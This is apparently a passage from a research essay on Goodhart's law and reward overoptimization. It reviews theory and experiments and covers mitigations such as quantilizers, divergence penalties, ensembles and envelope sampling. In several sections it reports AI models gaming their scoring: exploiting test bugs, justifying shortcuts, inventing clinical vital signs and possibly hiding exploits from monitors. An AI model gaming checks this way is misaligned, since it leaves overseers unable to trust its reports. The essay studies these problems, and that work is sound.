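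The decline is small in the published figures for best-of-N. The crowdworkers preferred 44.3 per cent of the original model's answers, compared with about 51 per cent of those selected at N = 16 and 50.7 per cent at N = 1,024. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the last two are indistinguishable. Comparing 64 times as many answers brought no detectable improvement, but it didn't undo the earlier gain. Reinforcement learning peaked at 55.1 per cent.

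The decline disappeared when a single version of GPT-4 replaced people as both the source of training labels and the judge. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human judges about as often as another person did, but its judgments were much more consistent. To reproduce the decline, Dubois and colleagues had to use 13 simulated judges and reverse a quarter of the training labels at random. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that performance with labels this noisy fell once N exceeded 16.

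They suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to over-optimize. If so, the 2022 curves probably understate the problem for reward models of the same size trained on people's choices, because the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent. Gao and colleagues probably saw a decline anyway because most of their proxies were far smaller than the gold model.

Experiments with people are rare partly because small differences are hard to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, finds that most comparisons between models need far more judgments than researchers usually collect, and that an inconclusive result often means the test was too small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 51 to 49 per cent, a researcher would need about 9,800 independent judgments at each point. Dubois and colleagues paid about 30 cents a judgment,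 and at that price each point on a curve would cost roughly $3,000. That is expensive for an academic group that wants dozens of points, but not for a large AI company.

Some studies from 2025 and 2026 use another model as the judge or rely on very few human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) calls human evaluation too expensive and too slow for tracking a training run, and uses GPT-4o instead. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of image generators, one author judged the outputs for 30 prompts.

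*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) includes a larger human check. Two authors judged 200 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's answer 70 and 71.5 per cent of the time, close to the model judge's 68.5 per cent. But they pooled pairs from all stages of training, so the model judge could be right on average and still miss a decline at the end, where overoptimization would appear.

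Human judges don't measure V perfectly either. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* preferred longer answers, and choosing the best of 16 raised the average length from 278 characters to 570, so part of the measured gain may come from that preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no settled opinion on the value-laden questions they label and make one up on the spot. In two data sets used for RLHF, removing the least consistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. On questions like these, replacing the gold model with a panel of labelers would give the experiment a different T, which might still differ from V.

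## Whether more capable optimizers do more damage

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger language model started to over-optimize its proxy no sooner than a smaller one. Yudkowsky had predicted on Arbital that the curse would worsen as an AI became more powerful, because a wider search should find smaller flaws that a weaker AI would never reach.

If an agent gains new options and keeps its old ones, the highest U it can reach cannot fall. V can rise or fall, because the new options may include both better ones and ones that the proxy overrates. Capability can also mean skill at the task itself, which raises V directly. Predicting that more capable optimizers do more damage therefore requires a reason to expect the new options with the highest U to be bad.

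### When the proxy leaves something out

One possible reason is that designers tend to leave whatever is hard to measure out of the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use the example of a website that recommends content. V is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers define U as revenue plus engagement quality, which are easier to measure than community well-being.

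Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, the other two start at 7 each, and the system moves resources evenly from the second pair to the first.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

V peaks when all four quantities are equal, so a weak optimizer that got stuck there would produce the best possible result. A stronger optimizer continues past that point because U does not include diversity or well-being. Over the last 1 per cent of U, V falls from 16 to 14.1, which is below its starting value. V would end at 14.1 whichever two of the four quantities the designers had put into U.

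Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, every omitted quantity is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to increase U. This need not be a disaster, and in the table the omitted quantities stop at zero. Their main theorem gives conditions under which V eventually falls below any given level, whatever algorithm the system uses and whichever quantities the proxy includes.

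The theorem requires that at least one omitted quantity can fall far enough, and that the states that are both possible and acceptable form a bounded region, so that going far enough in any direction leads somewhere impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce such a region, because each further unit of revenue is then worth less compared with what it takes to get it. Without diminishing returns, the theorem's conclusion can fail. Suppose V is x + y, U is x, and x + y can't exceed 10. A system can then raise x forever by lowering y by the same amount, and V stays at 10.

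The theorem also assumes that the system can trade away whatever the proxy omits. The Breakout agent can only move a paddle, so it has little to trade. A more capable agent with more ways of acting on the world is more likely to be able to make such trades, which is a better reason for Yudkowsky's prediction than the number of options alone.

### How a limit can turn gains into losses

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why V rises and then falls. They study small decision problems in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. Every reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more reward the further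 its point lies in that direction.

A walker in a fenced field gives a two-dimensional version. U is how far north he gets, and V is how far he gets in a direction 60 degrees east of north. At first he walks due north, and each metre also increases V by half a metre. Then he reaches a fence that runs 60 degrees west of north, and he follows it because that still takes him further north. Each metre along the fence takes him half a metre north and reduces V by half a metre.

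In the real problem, a policy reaches a fence when it has stopped taking some action and so can't take it any less often. Each stretch of the path gains less U per step than the one before, so the path turns further from the direction of U. This makes it more likely to point away from V as well, so V becomes more likely to decline as optimization continues. A decline is less likely if U and V point in nearly the same direction.

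To find out how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated grids, trees and random problems with up to 512 states. For each problem they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as V, and blended the two in different proportions to get proxies that ranged from nearly perfect to almost unrelated. Across 30,400 data points, V fell from its peak in 19.3 per cent of cases. It fell less for agents that gave little weight to later rewards.

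The 19.3 per cent figure is an average over good and bad proxies for random goals, so it is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail. It also includes cases where V fell from its peak but stayed well above its level under a random policy. But in about four-fifths of these cases, even the strongest optimization the researchers tried did not lower V from its peak.

### How much information a safe goal needs

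In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue for the much stronger claim that a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless that goal contains an impractically large amount of information about V.

In their model, V gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer must choose U before the AI learns how its environment works. Once it has learned this, the AI chooses the policy with the highest expected U.

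Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The contemporary baseline is the best average V that a policy can achieve if nobody used any knowledge of the environment or the goal to choose it. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial baseline is the average V when a highly capable AI optimizes a goal that has nothing to do with V. Such an AI would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and people would probably value almost nothing about the result. They assume that the primordial baseline is close to zero and the contemporary one much higher. They pick a threshold between the two and call an average result below it catastrophic, so a catastrophe in this sense is worse than doing nothing.

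Their first theorem gives the minimum information that U must contain about V for the AI to stay at or above the threshold. Let c be the threshold, and let b be the primordial baseline plus half its standard deviation. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable AI trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face, and a is the highest attainability of any outcome. The minimum number of bits is

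(1/a) · [ c·log₂(c/b) + (1−c)·log₂((1−c)/(1−b)) ]

The bracketed term is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities c and b. It is roughly c times the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable and so has to supply alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the AI needs a list of about a million safe ones.

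Take an attainability of one in a million, a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001. The first term in the bracket is 4.48 and the second is −0.50, so the bracket is 3.98 and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A person's choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so a designer who relied entirely on such choices would need at least 4 million of them. That is about thirteen times as many comparisons as Aouad and colleagues used for any one proxy, but a large company could collect them. (Four million bits might still not be enough, since the theorem gives only a minimum.)

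The minimum changes enormously with the inputs. The threshold is 0.5 throughout the table.

| Attainability | Baseline b | Minimum information | Size as a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 4,000 bits | 0.5 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 4 million bits | 0.5 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 2^−1000 | 499 million bits | 62 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 2^−1000 | 499 billion bits | 62 gigabytes |

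Marklund and colleagues give far larger figures for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome here is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the length of the record doesn't determine the minimum, because most of what is in a company's logs doesn't matter to the company. For the bracket to reach even one terabyte, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, which means a record would be acceptable only if trillions of yes-or-no details were all right. If only a thousand of those details mattered, the minimum for a list of a million outcomes would be tens of megabytes.

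The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Knowing that one record is good would then give the AI no information about another that differs from it by a single character. Nobody could train a useful reward model under this assumption, because a reward model works only if similar answers tend to have similar value.

A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the groups are still independent of each other. The minimum now depends on the chance that the AI can attain at least one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues expect this to help very little, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable. If an environment that rules out one outcome also rules out the rest of its group, a group is as hard to attain as a single outcome.

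The minimum is much lower if attainability varies within a group. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63 per cent. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, the minimum falls from 4 million bits to about 6. Real outcomes probably lie between these extremes, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work.

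Greater power can even reduce the information needed. If an AI could bring about any outcome it was told to, attainability would be 1, and its designers would need to identify only one safe outcome. With the same threshold and baseline, the minimum would be 4 bits. So the conclusion that safe goals are impractical for very capable AI comes from the guesses about attainability, the baseline and how far values generalize, not from the theorem alone.

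### Why a moderately capable AI may do best

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result that they call Goldilocks' Law. They limit the AI's capability by making it choose the policy π that maximizes

λ · E[U] − KL(π ‖ π₀)

Developers use the same penalty in RLHF, where 1/β takes the place of λ. Here π₀ picks at random among the best policies one could choose without knowing the environment or the goal. If λ is zero, the AI ignores U and achieves the contemporary baseline. If λ is very large, it optimizes U almost without restraint, and the result is catastrophic when U contains too little information about V.

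According to the theorem, there is always some U that the designer can communicate, however few bits are available, and some λ between the extremes for which average V is above the contemporary baseline. The only other requirement is that some of the policies π₀ picks from may turn out better than others. A moderately capable AI can therefore do better than both an AI that does nothing useful and one that optimizes a poor goal perfectly.

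The theorem gives no method for finding the right λ, and the gain may be tiny. It also shows only that some suitable U exists, so a designer with a different U of the same size may find that no setting helps. Still, the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured has the shape one would expect from the theorem, and the gain there was substantial.

### How often models exploit their scoring

Early experiments on flawed rewards used simulated worlds. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments. Karwowski and colleagues report that most of these proxies led to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in a way the designer didn't intend. Marklund and colleagues cite the paper to support limiting an AI's capability.

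Recent experiments mostly test language models that write and run code. Here U is the score from an automatic test, and V is whether the model did the work as intended. U and V can differ enough to make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out.

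| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR regards none of these estimates as robust. Even the lowest could be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. That fits the prediction that more capable models do more damage, but one result isn't enough to establish a trend, and METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions also affects the rate.

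Comparisons between many models don't show that capability by itself increases exploitation. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave thirteen models realistic tasks, such as analysing logs and speeding up code, that could be solved honestly or by a shortcut. The hard versions took about twice as many steps to solve honestly and left the same shortcuts open. The table gives results for six of the models.

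| Model | Success rate | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded almost equally often, but only o3 exploited the standard tasks. Across all thirteen models, the correlation between success and exploitation is only about 0.26. Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 share a design and initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly by having it imitate examples. Thaman considers this comparison strong evidence that reinforcement learning encourages exploitation, but not proof, because the later training also differed in other ways.

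All thirteen models had a higher exploit rate on the hard tasks. For the two models whose rate started at zero, the increase is too small to be significant by itself, but thirteen increases out of thirteen are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Other studies also suggest that task difficulty matters. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used 154 programming problems, nine of which had faulty tests or tests that rejected valid answers. OpenAI's coding agent exploited the tests on four of these nine, compared with one of the other 145. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compared eight models on twenty tasks and found that more of the models tended to attempt exploits on harder tasks.

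Gabor and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found no significant trend in exploitation over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability rose. But they used the same problems for every model and can't rule out that exploitation has moved to harder tasks.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of capability and task length. They asked coding agents to build thirty programs, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set of tests that combined those features. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, so the gap between the two pass rates is a fair measure of how far U exceeds V.

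More capable models had smaller gaps, but even the best had some. The gap grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile, the edge of the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Not all of the gap is exploitation, because an honest programmer can also write features that work separately but fail together.

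Of these experiments, the one by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to testing what Yudkowsky predicted. They kept the model fixed and let it go on revising its program. The typical gap never disappeared, and the worst gaps often grew. Extra search gave the agents more chances to fix their programs, but also more chances to find changes that helped only on the visible tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports something similar in a word game that contained a way to cheat. Models often discovered the cheat only after several games, and those that had used it once were much more likely to cheat again.

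These rates can't be combined into one figure for how capability affects exploitation, because the studies define exploits differently and offer different opportunities for them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, warns against pooling them and draws no general conclusion about scale. The evidence does suggest that a more capable model exploits less on a task it can now do honestly, and that any model exploits more when a task gets harder to do honestly.

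### Aiming at the score and being selected for it

In most of these exploits, the model finds a weakness in its test and uses it. This is closer to the accountants in Yudkowsky's banking example, and to adversarial Goodhart, than to the neutral selection he describes. Among the models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72 per cent of exploits came with an explicit justification. The models often presented the shortcut as an ordinary way to save time.

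One way to tell the two apart is by whether the failure depends on knowing how answers are scored. Failure under best-of-N does not, because whoever writes the answers need not know the reward model exists. But the exploits in Thaman's tasks required the model to notice something about how the task was set up or checked.

Neutral selection can still produce a model that aims at the score. Suppose a model exploits the test in 1 per cent of its attempts, exploits always pass, and the developer repeatedly trains the model to imitate whatever passed. The table shows the share of attempts that are exploits after each round, assuming the model gets no better at passing without exploits.

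| Honest attempts that pass | Exploits after one round | Exploits after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 56% |
| 2% | 34% | 99.9% |

In this example, the training procedure keeps only what scores well, even though nobody wants the model to exploit the test. This hardly matters on easy tasks, because honest attempts pass nearly as often as exploits. On hard tasks, exploits soon become more common than honest attempts. The example is much simpler than real training, but it is consistent with the gap between the two DeepSeek models and shows why skill can protect against the curse. Until its developers train it on harder tasks, a model moves up the table as it gets better at honest work.

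A low measured rate might also mean that a model has become better at hiding its exploits. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour fairly overt, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because the model might have learned to evade detection. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until the monitors find nothing is selecting for a low detection rate, which is also a proxy.

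## Methods that limit the damage, and where each one leaks

On his Arbital page about the curse, Yudkowsky suggests two ways to reduce it. An AI could optimize mildly, settling for a result that is good enough, or use conservative strategies, staying close to plans and examples that people have already approved. Either would keep the search out of most places where the proxy U badly overstates the true value V. But he warns that if the definition of "mild" or "conservative" has a flaw, the search may settle on the options where the definition fails.

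The straight-line model of drug doses shows how this could happen to a conservative boundary. With the peak at 0.99, a cap of 0.99 gave the best possible outcome, but a cap of 0.995 would halve it, because optimizing the model always selects the highest dose allowed.

### Why "good enough" is hard to define

Arbital's *Mild optimization* imagines an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. Giving the AI a goal it can fully achieve, worth 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, doesn't make it mild. The AI can never be certain it has succeeded, so it prefers a 0.9999 chance of a pink car to a 0.999 chance, and it may use up every resource it can reach to improve the odds.

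The designers could instead let the AI carry out any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. This rule, called satisficing, permits mild plans, but it also permits a plan that covers the planet in pink cars and has a 99.999999 per cent chance of success. An AI that can modify itself could also satisfy the rule by becoming a maximizer, since a maximizer would very probably get the car painted.

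Penalizing side effects doesn't solve the problem either, because the measure of impact is another proxy. An AI that tries as hard as possible to minimize that measure will find the flaws in it.

### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed choosing at random among good options instead of taking the best one. The designers start from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. A quantilizer ranks these actions by U, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random using the original weights. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it comes closer to always picking the action with the highest U among those a person might take.

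Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q multiplies the probability of what remains by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that U leaves out, so that V = U − c, and suppose that c is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

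expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ

Suppose an AI chooses trading plans, and the trusted distribution is the behaviour of professional traders. One in 10 million of their plans would accidentally crash the market and do $10 billion of damage that U doesn't count. The other plans have no hidden cost, so the average hidden cost is $1,000 a plan. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent has an average hidden cost of at most $100,000 a plan, and each plan it picks has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing the market. A maximizer crashes the market every time if that is the most profitable plan available.

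The protection is expensive because the limit on cost grows much faster than the score. If scores follow a bell curve, the figures are:

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Largest possible multiple of the trusted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 10 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 4.95 | 1,000,000 |

Still, no other strategy within the same limit does better, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's results. To explain why, Arbital imagines an adversary who can make any outcome terrible, provided that the average harm under ordinary behaviour stays low. The adversary can make an outcome very bad only if ordinary behaviour rarely produces it, so it would target any such outcome that the AI made very likely. The best defence is to spread the choice over many good outcomes.

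The 1/q limit follows from simple arithmetic, so a better search can't get around it. The weak point is the trusted distribution, which has to make dangerous actions rare. In the trading example, a quantilizer with q set to one in 10 million may crash the market every time, because the top fraction may contain only actions that crash it. Building a maximizer also has to be rare. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under the trusted distribution. But it isn't bizarre if the people whose behaviour defines the distribution routinely hand their work to powerful AI systems.

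Quantilizers also do badly in repeated decisions. If an AI makes ten decisions and chooses from the top 10 per cent each time, a sequence of ten actions can become 10 billion times likelier than under the trusted distribution. If the AI instead ranks complete policies and chooses once from the top 10 per cent, no sequence can become more than 10 times likelier. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes an efficient way to do this for an agent that moves between a finite number of states. The method still relies on the assumptions that the unknown cost is never negative and that its average under the trusted behaviour is limited.

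Quantilization's guarantee assumes that U only leaves out costs. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee weakens if U can also understate V, and disappears if there is no limit on how much. Suppose the lower-scoring half of a person's actions each have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the higher-scoring half each have a hidden cost of 1,000. On average, the person's behaviour has no net hidden cost, but a quantilizer that picks from the top half incurs a hidden cost of 1,000 every time. Plain imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee in such cases.

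He also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In one, the designer wanted a car to climb out of a valley quickly but rewarded it for being far to the right, so the optimizer parked on the right-hand hill instead of finishing. In another, a one-legged robot learned to lean forward and fall over. In a pinball game, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

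The quantilizers learned by imitating only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. They beat the optimizer on true performance in all three tasks, but beat plain imitation only with the robot. Carey overstates these results in the abstract by claiming that quantilization outperforms the baselines. The pinball result is the most disappointing, because pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since there were only 380 recorded pinball games and the top 1 per cent contained about four.

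### Replacing the KL penalty

A quantilizer limits how much likelier any single action can become, whereas the KL penalty developers usually apply limits only an average, so it can fail when rewards have heavy tails. In the earlier example, a policy raised the average score to 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats by making a tiny set of answers about 47 trillion times likelier.

The χ² divergence (pronounced "chi-squared") penalizes such increases much more heavily. It is the average, over answers drawn from the original policy π₀, of the squared change in relative probability:

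χ² = average over x drawn from π₀ of ( π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 )²

Because of the square, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applies, and the average of any quantity can change by at most σ√χ², where σ is the quantity's standard deviation under the original policy. In the example the scores had a standard deviation of 1, so raising their average by 15 requires a χ² of at least 225. The policy that looked almost identical to the original by KL divergence has a χ² of about 470 million.

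Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan use this divergence in *Correlated Proxies* (2025). They assume that U and V have a positive correlation r across the original policy's behaviour. If U and V are measured in standard deviations, U then equals rV plus a remainder that has no correlation with V and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Optimization can inflate the remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), which gives a lower limit on the real gain:

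gain in V ≥ ( gain in U − √((1 − r²)χ²) ) / r

With a correlation of 0.6 between U and V and a χ² divergence of 1, a policy that raises U by 0.9 standard deviations must raise V by at least 0.17. If it raises U by only 0.7, V might fall. This guarantee applies to V itself and doesn't require the errors to be light-tailed or independent of V.

Zhang and colleagues use a family called Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order α. As α approaches 1 the divergence becomes the KL divergence, at α = 2 it is log(1 + χ²), and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest increase in any answer's probability. They show that the policy with the highest average U within a given divergence has the form

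π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · max( U(x) − t, 0 )^(1/(α−1))

where the divergence limit determines the threshold t. (The exception is a limit loose enough to let the policy give only top-scoring answers.) As α becomes very large, the exponent approaches 0 and every answer above t gets the same boost, so the policy becomes a quantilizer.

At α = 2 the boost is proportional to the score. If t is below every possible score, the gain in V is exactly Cov(U, V)/(mean of U − t), so any positive correlation guarantees an improvement. But the gain is small. If the lowest score is 3 standard deviations below the mean and the correlation is 0.6, V rises by at most 0.2 standard deviations. To gain more, the developer has to raise t and discard low-scoring answers. The result then depends on how U and V are related among the remaining answers, which the overall correlation doesn't determine.

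The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues limits how far the proxy score U can rise within a given Rényi divergence, even with many kinds of heavy tails. This rules out an explosion in U but not a fall in V. To test V, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the stretched rewards that had made the gold score collapse under a KL penalty. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and then levelled off.

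Rényi penalties also prevented the decline when Zhang and colleagues attacked Skywork-Reward-V2. Part of the difference may come from weaker optimization, because they gave every order the same penalty weight. The Rényi divergence of a given policy never falls as the order rises, so a higher order usually means a heavier penalty. But under the Rényi penalties, the gold score kept rising with the proxy score as far as the runs went, which partly answers this objection.

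These penalties also have a practical weakness, because a training program has to estimate the divergence from a sample of answers. The answers whose probability increased most may be too rare to appear in that sample, so a policy could exploit the gap between the estimated penalty and the real one.

### How many answers to compare

Best-of-N sampling has a limit like a quantilizer's, because choosing the highest-scoring of N answers can't make any answer more than N times likelier. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most N times the original. There is a tighter limit on ordinary errors. If the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the original policy's answers is ε, its average error on the selected answers is at most

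ε × N / √(2N − 1)

For N = 16 this is 2.9ε, and for N = 8,192 it is 64ε. The second figure allows for a reward model that is accurate on almost all answers but very wrong about a few, which a large search will find.

Keeping N small limits these errors, but N also has to be large enough to find a good answer. If one answer in ten is good, 30 samples will include at least one about 96 per cent of the time, and errors can grow by a factor of at most 3.9. If only one in a hundred is good, the same chance of success takes about 300 samples, and the limit rises to 12. A better original model therefore needs fewer samples, which makes the search safer.

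In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can work well with the right N but suffers from reward hacking when N is too large. They also propose a more cautious way of selecting answers that doesn't get worse as the number of samples increases. It uses a penalty instead of a limit on N, and to set that penalty the developer still needs some idea of how large the reward model's errors are.

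### Several reward models instead of one

Another approach is to make U harder to exploit. A developer can train several reward models from different random starting points and combine their scores. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models. Pessimistic scoring uses the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty when the scores differ.

Suppose that five reward models each badly overrate 1 per cent of answers. If their mistakes are independent, all five will overrate only one answer in 10 billion, so taking the lowest of the five scores works almost perfectly. But if a tenth of each model's mistakes are common to all five, they will all overrate one answer in a thousand. A search through 8,192 answers will then find about eight of these, and adding more models doesn't remove them.

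The reward models in an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons, so they are likely to share mistakes. If the people who made the comparisons preferred longer answers, every model will probably reward length. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles help reduce overoptimization. In *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, because the members share some of their errors.

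Pessimistic scoring also penalizes good answers that are unfamiliar. Models tend to give conflicting scores to anything unlike their training data, so the policy loses some of its best answers along with the ones that exploit the scoring. The cautious robot in Lavaland had the same problem with an unfamiliar pot of gold.

### Choosing which outputs to check

Experts could correct shared mistakes if they saw them, but they can label only a few outputs, and a sample of ordinary outputs will rarely include those the proxy badly overrates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which outputs a developer should send to experts before training begins. The developer starts with an AI judge as the proxy, uses the experts' labels to correct it, and then trains the model against the corrected judge.

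They prove that the value lost by training on the corrected judge U instead of on V is at most

(C / 2β) × variance of (U − V) over the distribution of labeled outputs

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. C measures how much more common training could make any output than it was among those sent to the experts. If C is 1,000, a small remaining error on a rare output can count a thousandfold.

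Envelope sampling keeps C as low as possible. For each output, it finds the highest probability that training on any reward function close to the current judge could give that output. It then samples outputs in proportion to these maximum probabilities. In practice, the developer trains a model against the uncorrected judge, samples from it, and gives extra weight to its rarer outputs. The developer deliberately lets the model exploit the judge and then shows the results to experts.

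The researchers tested the idea on trivia questions where the user had said they believed a wrong answer. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, was wrong only 3.1 per cent of the time, but the judge rewarded agreeing with the user. Optimizing against this judge raised the error rate to 37.7 per cent. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers still left the error rate above 33 per cent. With 256 labels from the envelope, it fell to 2.1 per cent. This was an unusually clean test, since each question had only two possible answers and they calculated the effect of training instead of carrying it out.

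In their other experiment, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured, scored well. Another AI model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing just eight labeled notes.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score (0 to 1) |
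|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labeling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labeling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the harm but barely improved quality over the untrained model. The labels and quality scores came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not from physicians. In terms of Yudkowsky's argument about uncertain goals, the experiment reduces the gap between U and the formal target T but doesn't correct any mistakes in Terra's judgement.

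The theory assumes that both V and the corrected judge are close to the original judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that developers typically cannot verify this. If the correction makes the judge overrate some output that the original judge disliked, envelope sampling will probably have missed that output. The developer would have to repeat the process to find the new flaw, and Dandapanthula and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work.

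### Whether to set a limit in advance

Nearly all these methods require someone to choose a setting, such as q, N or the weight of a penalty. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers of general-purpose AI can't know where the safe setting ends. Even with a perfect objective, a trained model would fall short of it, because its capacity and data are limited and training stops before finding the best solution. The objective is also wrong, because nobody can write V down. Developers therefore can't calculate how heavy the tail of the error is, so they can't predict when more optimization will start to do harm. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimization, and warns that AI systems may otherwise escape human control.

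The premises about error are hard to dispute, but they don't show that harmful optimization is likely. Small errors everywhere cause only small losses. Developers can also detect some declines without a formula for V by asking people to compare outputs from different stages of training, as Dubois and colleagues did. The argument is stronger for harms that people can't reverse or can't recognize, because a developer who finds the limit only after passing it may not get another chance.

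One proposal is to limit optimization, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the size of the model. It doesn't include a way to calculate how large the margin should be. Restricting model size could make the problem worse, since in the coding experiments by Zhao and colleagues the more capable models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results. Developers would also have to decide how to measure optimization. A limit of 0.001 nats of KL divergence would have allowed the policy that made some answers 47 trillion times likelier, even though that limit sounds extremely strict.

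The table compares the methods by what they restrict and where they are most likely to fail.

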